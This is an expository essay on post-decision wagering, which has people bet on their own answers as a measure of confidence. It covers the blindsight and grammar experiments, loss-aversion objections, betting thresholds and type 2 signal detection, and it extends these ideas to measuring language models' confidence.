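# Post-decision wagering and loss aversion in measuring language model confidence

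## What it means to bet on one's own answer

In post-decision wagering, a person answers a question and then bets on whether the answer is right. The experimenter treats the size of the bet as a sign of confidence. Psychologists have used the procedure with adults, young children and rhesus monkeys, mostly to study conscious awareness, and the stakes have been money, sweets or tokens. Researchers now offer the same kind of bet to language models.

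In one trial, a faint pattern may or may not appear on a screen. The participant says that it did, then bets either 50 pence or £1 on being right. A correct answer wins the amount staked, and a wrong answer loses it. The participant is never asked how confident they felt. Persaud, who helped introduce the method, states its underlying assumption in the encyclopedia article *Post-decision wagering* (2009), which is that people who are aware that they are right will place the high bet.

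The arithmetic supports that assumption, at least for someone who wants the money. A person who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 40 pence on a £1 bet and 20 pence on a 50-pence bet. Anyone who knows they are right more than half the time should therefore bet high every time.

The main reason to have people bet cash on their answers, rather than just ask how confident they are, is that a bet gives them a motive to reveal what they know. They lose nothing by answering a question about confidence badly. People with a faint hunch may call it a guess, out of embarrassment or because they can't put the hunch into words, and the experimenter then records less knowledge than they have. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey opened the 2007 paper that brought the betting method to wide notice by objecting that people rating their confidence have no motive to reveal what they know.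 Bownds (2007) reproduces the passage in *Objective measurement of awareness*.

Persaud adds that one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, and that even specialists struggle to define "aware", whereas a bettor only has to understand how to bet. How a question is asked can also matter a great deal. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who pulled her hand away from him after he had pricked it with a hidden pin, though she denied remembering the pin. He kept asking why she had pulled away, and she eventually replied that one never knows who might have a pin in his hand.

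### The three experiments of 2007

The first subject was a man known in the scientific literature as GY. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) recounts that a traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain, and GY says he has lost his vision to the right. Yet he has blindsight, meaning that when experimenters make him guess about things on his blind side, he does far better than chance.

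Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had GY say whether a small, faint grating was present on his blind side and then bet on his answer. The stakes were £1 or 50p, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. He was right on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But he bet high after only 48% of his correct answers, according to the neuroscientist Christof Koch in Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*. When GY could consciously see the stimulus, he did bet high. His caution on the blind side cost him money, since over 100 trials at 70% accuracy, betting £1 every time would earn £40 on average, while choosing the stake by coin toss would earn £30. The experimenters concluded that GY was detecting the grating without being aware that he was right.

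The other two experiments used healthy volunteers. In the artificial grammar task, people memorise strings of letters such as XMTVR. Afterwards they learn that the strings followed a set of rules, but not what the rules are. They then judge whether new strings obey the rules, and in this version they bet on each judgement. Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet* gives the stakes as $2 or $4. The volunteers classified 81% of strings correctly. They bet high after 45% of correct judgements and 32% of wrong ones.

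Those last two numbers work out to about 86% accuracy on high bets and 78% on low ones. The volunteers therefore had some sense of when they were right, but they also knew a good deal that their bets did not reflect. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, interpret the result in much the same way, as evidence of some conscious and some unconscious knowledge.

The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which players turn over cards from four decks. Each card wins or loses money. Two decks pay off in the long run and two lose, and players have to discover which are which. Persaud and colleagues had players bet $20 or $40 on each chosen card before turning it over. Players learned to favour the good decks well before their betting improved. By Koch's account in Scientific American, they usually turned over at least 30 cards from those decks before they began to bet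 aggressively on them.

In earlier work on this task, Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked players open-ended questions and concluded that people choose well before they know why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions and concluded that the players knew all along. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey then ran a variant in which they questioned players about the game every tenth card, and the lag between good choices and good bets disappeared. They suggested that detailed questions make people aware of things they had not noticed they knew. If so, asking changes the state the experimenter wants to measure, which is probably the best argument for using bets instead of questions. But this argument assumes that good bets lag behind good choices because players lack awareness. Questioning may instead make players more confident about the decks because they have just had to review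 them.

### What the bets were measuring

Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, objected to the claim that wagering measures awareness directly, as made in the 2007 paper *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*. His reply, *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (Seth, 2008), distinguishes a judgement about one's own performance from the experience of seeing something. ("Metacognitive" means concerned with one's own thinking.) GY's bet on the grating depends on whether he thinks his "yes" was correct, which is a separate question from whether he had any visual experience of the grating. People can have a clear experience and still doubt their answer, or feel sure of an answer without any such experience.

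Persaud had raised almost the same complaint about confidence ratings, telling Scientific American that they test whether people are "aware of their awareness" and not whether they are aware. Seth argues that this is also true of bets. He also held that, for measuring consciousness directly, "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job", as Persaud quotes him. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review by Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), supports Seth's view. It also cites the philosopher David Rosenthal, who holds that even if every other objection were met, a bet would still be an indirect measure, much like an ordinary confidence judgement.

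Anyone interested in confidence for its own sake can accept all of this, because the confidence they want to measure is a judgement about whether one's own answer is right. A second objection is more serious because it casts doubt on whether the bet measures even that judgement.

People tend to be loss averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person may therefore bet low to limit the possible loss, even when fairly sure of the answer. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised this objection to the wagering experiments in 2008, and Persaud sets out the fact behind it. Someone who is purely guessing between two options breaks even on average whatever the stake, so expected winnings give them no reason to prefer the low bet. The method nevertheless needs guessers to bet low, and loss aversion is a likely reason why they do. But loss aversion may also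 make the method misjudge the confidence of people who are only moderately sure.

Persaud argues that experimenters can deal with differences in how people value money by testing the same person under two conditions, and GY did bet high when he could see. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that he was indifferent to the money or never willing to risk £1, but it is a weaker reply to loss aversion. Someone who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains will bet high when 95% sure and low when 70% sure, so the same attitude to loss could explain GY's bets in both conditions. Phillips offers a related account of blindsight in general, in which patients do see consciously, though very poorly, and are unusually cautious about saying so.

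The 48% is also less reliable than it looks. The experimenters took it as no better than the 50% expected by chance, but Fleming and Dolan (2010) point out in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* that changing the size of the stakes alone can raise or lower this percentage, and their experiment confirmed this.

Dienes and Seth tested the claim that a prize draws out knowledge people otherwise keep to themselves. They gave the grammar task to 70 students, of whom 40 staked one or two sweets on each answer and 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups learned the grammar about equally well, with 65% and 67% of strings correct. The bettors showed less confidence than the verbal group, whereas the claim predicts they would show more. Low bets made up 63% of all bets, while "guess" made up 46% of the verbal judgements. Bets were also no better than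 verbal judgements at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher on high bets than on low ones, and 15.2 points higher on "sure" than on "guess", but chance could explain the difference between the methods. The bettors' results also varied with how much they disliked risk, which the experimenters gauged by asking what they would pay for a lottery ticket. The experimenters found no reliable link of that kind in the verbal group.

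The prize was only a sweet, and nobody who finished in debt had to pay. Larger sums might have revealed more of what people knew, but they would also have given people more to lose.

People also don't seem to bet in the way that would maximize their average winnings. Dienes and Seth describe an earlier experiment by Wendy Shields and colleagues in which people could stake one, two or three tokens. Anyone with the slightest confidence should stake three, and for someone who is purely guessing the stake makes no difference on average, so there is never a reason to prefer two. But people did stake two, and they were right more often when they did than when they staked one. They seem to have used the stakes as a rough scale of confidence, which is useful to the experimenter but contradicts an assumption behind the method.

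### Confidence in people and in language models

From here on, "confidence" means the subject's own probability, p, that its answer is correct. If p is 0.7, the subject gives its answer a 70% chance of being right.

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Someone is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A student who gets 70 out of 100 questions right and says "70%" about every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, since the number never changes. A student who says 99% about every right answer and 95% about every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is far too confident about the errors.

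A choice between a high and a low stake doesn't state a probability, so it can't show calibration directly. It can show discrimination, but only if the experimenter also looks at the bets after wrong answers. The grammar volunteers bet high after 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones, which is evidence of some discrimination. GY bet high after 48% of correct answers, but that figure alone isn't evidence either way, because someone who bet high on everything would score 100% without knowing which answers were right.

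There are two usual ways to measure a language model's confidence without a bet. The simpler is to ask the model to give its answer along with a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Researchers call the result verbal confidence. It is the counterpart of the confidence rating in people and has a similar weakness, because the number is also text that the model produces, and the wording of the request can affect it.

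The other way to measure a model's confidence is to read it from the probabilities the model computes, a method with no close counterpart in human experiments. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the experimenter can read the probability the model gives to each letter. If "B" gets 0.85, then 0.85 serves as the model's confidence in B. This is called log-probability confidence because software usually reports the logarithms of the probabilities. For a longer answer, the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, or adds their logarithms, but the result is harder to interpret. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each wording gets a modest probability even though the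 model almost never gives a different city. Log-probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce particular words, so they indicate its confidence in a claim only when the format of the question ties the claim to a specific wording.

The two readings can differ. A model may assign a probability of 0.6 to option B and then write that it is 95% sure. Either number may differ from p, the quantity that a bet is supposed to depend on, but the experimenter can compare the bet with both.

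The original argument for betting was about motive, and it does not carry over to language models as it stands. A model's stake is usually a number of points or dollars in a prompt, and winning or losing changes nothing for the model unless someone trains it on the outcome. But a bet is still a choice under stated payoffs, which makes it closer than a percentage is to the choices that people want models to make sensibly, such as whether to answer a question at all when a wrong answer would do harm.

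Language models might also pick up loss aversion from the human writing they are trained on, since the people in it mostly hate to lose. It would be rash to assume either that a model bets only to maximize its expected payoff or that it bets as people do.

Suppose a model answers a question and then stakes 1 point on its answer when it could have staked 10. It gains the stake if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. If its confidence is 45%, the small bet is sensible. But it would also make the small bet at 60% confidence if it weighed losses twice as heavily as gains. The experimenter sees a stake of 1 point in both cases, and can't tell from the stake alone whether the model has low confidence or is avoiding the loss.

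## How payoffs turn confidence into a bet

The confidence someone needs for a large bet to make sense depends on how much they could win or lose and how heavily they weigh gains and losses. Their betting threshold is the lowest confidence at which they make a large bet.

Take the stakes of 50 pence and £1 again. Someone with confidence p who stakes an amount x wins x with probability p and loses x with probability 1 − p, so on average they gain

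px − (1 − p)x = (2p − 1)x.

Moving from the low stake L to the high stake H therefore adds (2p − 1)(H − L) to their expected winnings. Since H is larger than L, this is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it. Larger stakes make a bad bet more expensive, but the threshold is the same whether the stakes are 50 pence and £1 or £1 and £1,000.

All this assumes that a pound lost counts for exactly as much as a pound won. If losses weigh λ times as much as equal gains, a stake of x is worth px − λ(1 − p)x to the bettor, and the high bet is better when

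p/(1 − p) > λ.

The left-hand side is the odds of being right, so 75% confidence means odds of 3 to 1. As a probability, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.67 when λ is 2. A person with a λ of 2 who is 65% sure will always bet 50 pence, and will earn an average of 15 pence less per bet than if they had bet £1.

Some payoffs also take away k points for a wrong answer for every point they give for a right one, with k greater than 1. A bettor who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains should then bet high only when the odds of being right exceed λk. If k is 4, someone without loss aversion should bet high above 80% confidence, and someone with a λ of 2 will wait until 89%.

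| Loss-aversion coefficient (λ) | Threshold at k = 1 | Threshold at k = 2 | Threshold at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The same thresholds apply to the choice between answering and abstaining, as long as abstaining scores zero, because abstaining is then the same as staking nothing. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* cites Philip Higham's study of an aptitude test on which people could leave questions blank. Scores fell when the penalty for errors went up, and Higham attributed this to people becoming more cautious about which answers to give.

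For any other payoffs, the odds that the bolder choice is right must exceed its extra loss if wrong divided by its extra gain if right. Fleming and Dolan illustrate this with someone deciding whether a signal is present. A correct answer earns 10 pence, a missed signal costs 1 penny and a false alarm costs £1. Answering "yes" rather than "no" is £1.10 worse if there is no signal and 11 pence better if there is one. The person should therefore say "yes" only if the odds of a signal are at least 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

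The threshold depends only on the product of λ and k, so the threshold alone isn't enough to measure loss aversion. For example, a λ of 2 with a penalty ratio of 2 gives a threshold of 0.80, and so does a λ of 1 with a penalty ratio of 4. The experimenter sets k and can divide it out to find λ, but only if the subject believes the stated penalty.

Stronger loss aversion moves the threshold further, and estimates of its strength differ. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's well-known 1992 estimate of λ is 2.25, which gives a threshold of 0.69 at even odds. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, found values of only about 1.25 to 1.45 among students in Rotterdam, which give thresholds of 0.56 to 0.59. If the lower estimates are right, loss aversion would mislead an experimenter only about people who were barely better than guessing.

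### Why a low bet need not show ignorance

In a task with two possible answers, a person's confidence in the answer they choose should never be below 50%, because they could switch to the other one. At even odds, betting high is therefore never worse than betting low. Anyone who performs above chance earns the most by betting high every time.

Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris raised this point against the 2007 experiments in *Getting technical about awareness* (2008). It is a problem for the method because people can follow the best strategy, which is to always bet high, without knowing which of their answers are right. They only need to know that they are right more often than not. If everybody followed this strategy, there would be no low bets to analyse, so experimenters learn something from the stakes only because people don't bet in the way that earns the most.

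Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015) accept most of this but point out, in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, that always betting high is not the only strategy that earns the maximum. Someone who bets high when aware of the answer and low when they have no clue expects to earn just as much, because the size of the bet on a pure guess makes no difference on average. That is correct, but a tie is weak support for the method, since the payoffs give people no reason to prefer the strategy the experimenter needs. The strategies also tie only by the bettor's own estimate. If unconscious knowledge makes their supposed guesses right 60% of the time, they earn less on average by betting low on them, without realising it.

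Persaud, McLeod and Cowey took that lost money as evidence that GY, the man with blindsight, lacked awareness. According to Persaud, Clifford and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions made from noisy evidence, to show that someone who used a single body of evidence both to answer and to bet could have placed the same bets.

As a simpler example, suppose a man is 80% sure of his answer on 42 trials out of 100 and about 63% sure on the other 58, and that he is right exactly as often as he thinks. He gets 70 answers right overall, as GY did. If his λ is 2, his threshold is 0.67, so he bets high on the 42 surer trials and low on the rest. About 34 of his 70 correct answers then come with a high bet. That is 48%, the same as GY's figure, even though he knows precisely how likely he is to be right on every trial. His bets cost him about £7 of the £40 he could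 have expected from always betting high.

Persaud replied that wagering makes no assumption about whether people use the same information for the answer and the bet. If GY did use the same information, he made the profitable choice when answering and the unprofitable one when betting, which Persaud finds hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. But loss aversion easily explains it. To answer well, GY only had to pick the more likely option. Evidence that makes one option 63% likely is enough for that, but not for a high bet if the threshold is 0.67. The 48% is therefore compatible with GY being either aware or unaware of the grating.

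Schurger and Sher raised the other problem, also in 2008. The method relies on loss aversion to make guessers bet low, but a λ above 1 also raises the threshold for betting high above 0.5, so people who are moderately sure bet low as well.

No value of λ separates the two groups perfectly. At exactly 1, guessers are indifferent and may choose either stake. Below 1, where gains weigh more than losses, guessers bet high. A λ just above 1 would suit the experimenter best, since at 1.05 the threshold is only 0.51, but experimenters can't choose their participants' λ.

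Ferraioli and colleagues prove that wagering separates awareness from its absence if and only if the bettor is rational and risk-neutral and has no prior expectation about the next stimulus. Their proof also has to assume that guessers break the tie between high and low bets by betting low. Expectations matter because trials come in sequences. Someone who thinks a grating is "due" after several blank trials will let that hunch affect their confidence, and the experimenter can't separate the hunch from what the person saw.

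Some experimenters have tried to counter loss aversion through their instructions. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, the instructions told people that they could bet high all the time but should avoid always betting low, and that they should bet high even on a vague hunch. This was also meant to produce enough high bets to analyse. Such advice probably lowers the confidence at which subjects bet high, but nobody can say by how much, and a subject who takes it literally will bet high on everything.

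### Why the size of the stakes can matter

Loss aversion might seem to predict that people will become more cautious as the stakes rise. On its own it doesn't. The extra value of the high bet is

(H − L)[p − λ(1 − p)],

and the stakes appear only in the first bracket, which is always positive. Raising the high stake from £1 to £10 makes the gap between the two bets 19 times as large, but the sign still depends only on p and λ. A person with a λ of 2 has a threshold of 0.67 at every stake.

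To get an effect of stake size, Fleming and Dolan assumed that the subjective value of money is not proportional to the amount. They borrowed the idea from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In their model, winning an amount V has a value of V^r to the bettor and losing it has a value of −s·V^t, where r and t are both below 1. Exponents below 1 mean that each additional pound matters less than the one before, so winning £10 feels less than ten times as good as winning £1. The multiplier s is their index of loss aversion. They also require r to be smaller than t, so the value of a win grows more slowly with the amount than the pain of a loss does.

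The threshold then follows from the rule of extra loss over extra gain. The bettor should choose the high stake when

p/(1 − p) > s(H^t − L^t)/(H^r − L^r).

If r and t are equal, the two brackets cancel and the threshold odds are s. So curvature alone doesn't make the threshold depend on stake size in this model either, as long as gains and losses curve equally.

Suppose r is 0.7, t is 0.9, s is 2 and the low stake is 0.5. A high stake of 1 then has an extra loss of 2 × (1 − 0.536) = 0.928 and an extra gain of 1 − 0.616 = 0.384. Dividing the loss by the gain gives odds of 2.41 and a threshold of about 0.71. With a high stake of 10, the extra loss is 14.81 and the extra gain is 4.40, which gives odds of 3.37 and a threshold of about 0.77. A person who is 75% sure of every answer would bet high when the high stake is 1 and low when it is 10, even though they know the same things in both games.

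This happens because losses weigh more heavily relative to equal gains as the amount grows. With these numbers, a loss of £1 weighs twice as much as an equal gain, and a loss of £10 about 3.2 times as much. So s is not quite λ, because s depends on the unit of money. If the same person's preferences were written in pence, s would be about 0.8.

Fleming and Dolan's participants bet high less often as the high stake rose, as the model predicts. But the model predicts this only because it assumes that r is smaller than t. If r were larger, the threshold would fall as the stakes grew. Other measurements give only weak support for a large gap between r and t. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon fitted exponents to students' choices, and the typical values lay between 0.80 and 0.89 and were almost the same for gains and losses. The widest gap they found was 0.80 for gains and 0.84 for losses. With those values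 and s still at 2, raising the high stake from 1 to 10 moves the threshold only from 0.67 to 0.69.

Loss aversion could also grow with the stakes, which would produce the same effect. In an experiment by Eyal Ert and Ido Erev that Bleichrodt and L'Haridon describe, 78% of people turned down an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52% turned down the same bet for 10 shekels. Ert and Erev concluded that loss aversion disappears when little is at stake.

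Bleichrodt and L'Haridon tested whether loss aversion changes with the size of the stakes. They compared two groups of students, one of which considered amounts 200 times as large as the other. For individuals, λ was slightly higher with large amounts, but chance could explain the difference. A comparison of group medians showed a reliable rise, from about 1.4 to 1.7. At even odds, that would raise the threshold for accepting a bet from 0.58 to 0.63. The payoffs were all hypothetical, since few people would agree to risk losing €2,000 in an experiment. The small amounts were around €10, well above Ert and Erev's 10 shekels.

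They also argue that whether people accept even gambles is a poor test of loss aversion, because people don't always give probabilities their proper weight. In their example, someone treats a 50% chance of winning as 0.5 but a 50% chance of losing as 0.4, and has a λ of 1.25. The loss then counts for 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the win, so this person is indifferent to an even gamble and appears to have no loss aversion. The same problem affects bets on answers, where a threshold of 0.5 may hide loss aversion and misweighted probabilities that cancel out.

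### Choosing from a range of stakes

A bettor who maximises expected winnings and can choose any stake up to a maximum should stake the maximum when p, the probability of being correct, is above 0.5 and nothing when it is below. The expected gain from a stake x is (2p − 1)x, which is linear in x, so the best stake does not rise gradually with confidence. Adding loss aversion only moves the threshold to λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight given to losses relative to gains. A person who stakes 30 points out of 100 must therefore be doing something other than maximising expected points.

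Logarithmic utility does produce graded stakes. It means that each doubling of a person's money is worth the same to them, so going from £50 to £100 is as good as going from £100 to £200, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their bankroll at even odds then tries to maximise

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

At the best stake, a slightly larger f neither helps nor hurts, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

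f = 2p − 1.

Gamblers use the Kelly criterion to decide how much to bet given their confidence. At even odds, a person who is 60% sure stakes 20% of the bankroll, a person who is 95% sure stakes 90%, and a person who is less than 50% sure stakes nothing. If a wrong answer loses k times what a right one wins, the fraction to put at risk is p − k(1 − p), where p is the person's confidence. At 90% confidence and k = 4, that is half the bankroll.

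An experimenter who knew that someone bet this way could calculate their confidence from the stake, using p = (1 + f)/2. But the result is only as accurate as the assumption about utility. Suppose loss aversion makes the bettor multiply the second term by λ = 2. The best fraction becomes (p − λ(1 − p))/(p + λ(1 − p)), so at 75% confidence they stake 20% of the bankroll instead of 50%, and the experimenter would infer a confidence of 60%. Any confidence up to about 67% would produce a stake of zero.

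The best stake also depends on what the person regards as their bankroll. A stake can be a large part of the points they hold in the game, so if those points are the bankroll, the formula gives a cautious bet. A £1 stake is trivial if the bankroll is everything they own. Someone with logarithmic utility and total wealth of £1,000 should choose £1 over 50 pence at any confidence above about 50.04%.

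In the experiment Dienes and Seth describe, the people who staked two tokens out of three don't seem to have been maximising their expected tokens. Unless we know what rule they followed, we can't convert a stake of two tokens into a probability.

### Telling loss aversion from other reasons to bet low

If a subject bets 50 pence when their confidence is 70% or lower and £1 when it is higher, a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.3 would explain the pattern, but so would other attitudes to money.

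One alternative to loss aversion is curved utility, where the value of each extra pound changes as the amounts get larger. Loss aversion in the strict sense is a kink at zero, where the first penny lost matters more than the first penny gained. Economists have traditionally explained caution by curvature alone, with utility depending on a person's total wealth.

Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia, in *Why do people reject mixed gambles?*, summarise the economist Matthew Rabin's argument against this explanation for small bets. Many people turn down a coin toss that would win them $11 or lose them $10. If curvature were the reason, and they would turn it down however wealthy they were, their utility would have to bend so sharply that they would also refuse a coin toss that might lose them $100, no matter how much they could win. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Curvature can still matter for small stakes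 if people judge each bet on its own, as Fleming and Dolan's model assumes, but that is no longer the traditional explanation.

Another alternative is a fixed bias towards declining, since some people may lean towards the safer option whatever the amounts. Suppose that bettors attach a fixed penalty b to betting high, perhaps because it feels presumptuous, and are otherwise neutral. They bet high when (2p − 1)(H − L) exceeds b, so the threshold is 0.5 + b/(2(H − L)). Because b is fixed, the threshold falls towards 0.5 as the stakes grow.

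The accounts therefore differ on what should happen when the experimenter raises the high stake and leaves the low one at 50 pence. The thresholds below use Fleming and Dolan's utility function with the exponents from the example above, and a fixed bias worth 20 pence.

| Reason for betting low | High stake £1 | £2 | £5 | £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion only (λ = 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
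| Unequal curvature only (s = 1) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Unequal curvature with s = 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fixed bias only (b = 20 pence) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Changing the penalty ratio is a much weaker test. Suppose two people both have a threshold of 0.70 at even odds, one because of loss aversion and the other because of the fixed bias. If the penalty for a wrong answer quadruples, the loss-averse person's threshold rises to 0.90 and the other's to 0.88, a difference too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

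If the confidence threshold for betting rises with the stakes, that doesn't prove loss aversion. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people what they would pay for lotteries and found that their attitude to risk changed with the size of the stakes, even when the odds stayed the same and the payoff was always a gain or always a loss. Loss aversion is about how people weigh losses against gains, so it can't easily explain a change among gains alone.

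Gambles without losses are also useful because loss aversion should not affect them. Suppose a bettor can take £1 for certain, or receive £2 if their answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. The confidence threshold for gambling should be 0.5, but someone who values a gain of £V as V^0.7 will want to be 62% sure. The test fails if people come to think of the certain £1 as already theirs, because ending up with nothing then feels like a loss.

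Results from such gambles suggest that much of people's caution has little to do with losses. In Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's high-stakes group, 80% turned down an even chance of winning or losing €2,000, and 78% preferred a certain €1,000 to an even chance of €2,000. With the small amounts, the figures were 76% and 68%. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon argue that these choices are still compatible with loss aversion, and their separate measurements did find some. But people refused the gamble almost as often when they couldn't lose money, so the refusals are poor evidence of loss aversion.

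Zhao and colleagues tested directly for a fixed bias. They offered 49 people 200 gambles, each with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, with both amounts between $1 and $10. They then played one of each person's choices for real money. People refused 71.5% of the gambles and on average accepted only when the gain was at least 1.75 times the loss, which, taken alone, looks like a λ of 1.75.

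The experimenters also analysed how long each decision took. They assumed that a person gradually gathers evidence for and against a gamble and decides when it reaches a limit on either side. Loss aversion affects the evidence throughout the decision, whereas a bias present before the person considers the amounts starts them closer to refusing, so its effect should be strongest in quick decisions and fade in slow ones. Refusals were faster, averaging 1.30 seconds against 1.72 for acceptances, and the pattern remained after the experimenters controlled for how attractive each gamble was.

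When they fitted both explanations together, the average λ was 2.11, and about 78% of participants also leaned towards refusal from the start. They found no general sign of a fixed cost like b, which would act throughout the decision, and concluded that the early bias explained more of the refusals than loss aversion did. The early bias should also matter less as the difference between the two options grows, so it too predicts a lower threshold at higher stakes. People could refuse these coin tosses outright, and a low bet on one's own answer may not attract them in the same way. But a low bet is often the safe and obvious choice, and an experimenter who ignores the bias will count some of it as loss aversion.

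The obvious remedy is to measure each person's attitude to risk separately and use it to interpret their bets. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues tried this with 36 students in *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* (2012). The students played a modified version of the Iowa gambling task with stakes of $25 or $50 in play money. They also bet on similar gambles with the odds displayed as pie charts, which measured how cautious they were when they knew the odds.

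That measure predicted some of the players' caution with the cards, but they bet high much less often than it implied. The people who were most cautious with the pie charts were also not the most cautious with the cards. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the players' knowledge about the decks was unconscious. The players may also have been warier of odds they had to judge for themselves than of odds on a screen. If so, a λ measured with stated odds would give the wrong threshold for bets on their own answers.

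## Separating knowledge from willingness to bet

Experimenters can separate reluctance to bet from lack of knowledge by comparing how often someone bets high on right answers with how often they do so on wrong ones. Reluctance to risk money lowers both rates, whereas the two rates will be equal if the person can't tell which answers are right.

Psychologists call the answer a type 1 decision and the judgement about it a type 2 decision. Signal detection theory treats the bet as an attempt to detect one's own correct answers, which gives four possible outcomes. Fleming and Lau (2014) tabulate these outcomes for high and low confidence in *How to measure metacognition*, and the same table works for bets.

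| | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Hit | Miss |
| Incorrect answer | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct answers that get a high bet. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect answers that get one. Type 2 d′ measures discrimination, and the criterion c measures willingness to bet:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.99 for 84% and about −0.99 for 16%. Type 2 d′ and c are based on the assumption that each answer comes with some evidence that it is right, and that the bettor bets high whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. The evidence for correct answers forms one bell curve, and the evidence for incorrect answers forms another, lower down the scale. Type 2 d′ is the distance between the two peaks,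 and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between them. A higher c means the bettor is more reluctant to bet high.

Suppose a language model answers a set of questions and can bet either 1 point or a larger amount on each answer. The larger amount is 2 points in one round and 100 in another.

| | High bet of 2 points | High bet of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 84% | 50% |
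| False alarm rate, F | 50% | 16% |
| z(H) | 0.99 | 0 |
| z(F) | 0 | −0.99 |
| Type 2 d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Criterion c | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The model discriminates between its correct and incorrect answers equally well in both rounds, but it bets more cautiously in the second. This caution lowers the hit rate from 84% to 50%, and an experimenter who looked only at the hit rate might mistake the drop for worse discrimination.

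In this example, H minus F is also the same in both rounds, at 34 percentage points, because the two criteria are equally far from zero. If the model became even more cautious and bet high on 16% of correct answers and 2.3% of incorrect ones, the difference would shrink to about 14 points while d′ stayed at 0.99.

Another simple score is the share of bets that are high on correct answers or low on incorrect ones. If the model gets 80% of its answers right, this share drops from 77% to 57% between the two rounds, again with no change in discrimination. *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence* used this score for single trials, where d′ has no meaning, but used type 2 d′ to compare sets of real bets of 5 or 20 cents.

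The volunteers in the 2007 grammar experiment bet high after 45% of correct judgements and 32% of wrong ones. The same formulas give them a type 2 d′ of about 0.34 and a criterion of +0.3, so they discriminated weakly between correct and wrong judgements and were somewhat reluctant to bet high.

The criterion is a position on the scale of evidence, whereas the betting threshold is a probability. If the bettor is well calibrated and the bell curves are accurate, the threshold odds equal the overall odds of a correct answer multiplied by e^(d′c). If the model in the example gets half its answers right, its threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.62. If it gets 80% right, the same two criteria correspond to thresholds of 0.71 and 0.87. So a criterion of zero isn't necessarily neutral. At 80% accuracy and even odds, a bettor with the same d′ and no loss aversion should have a c of about −1.4, and one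 with a λ of 2 should have a c of about −0.7, so a negative criterion doesn't rule out loss aversion.

Researchers have found language models that differ mainly in their criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied the same formulas to a type 1 decision, whether a model should act. On a test of when to call a software tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost equal balanced accuracy, at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers also nudged the internal activity of copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. This moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity.

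### The limits of type 2 d′

Type 2 d′ depends on how hard the questions are. An ideal bettor uses all the evidence behind an answer when placing the bet. If this bettor bets high on half of their correct answers in a two-choice task, their type 2 d′ is 0.63 at 69% accuracy and 1.36 at 84%. The bettor uses the evidence equally well in both cases but has more of it in the easier task. An experimenter who compares two models with different accuracy can therefore easily mistake the better-informed model for the more self-aware one. Comparing one model's bets at two stakes avoids this problem if the answers are the same in both conditions, for example because the model learns the stake only after answering.

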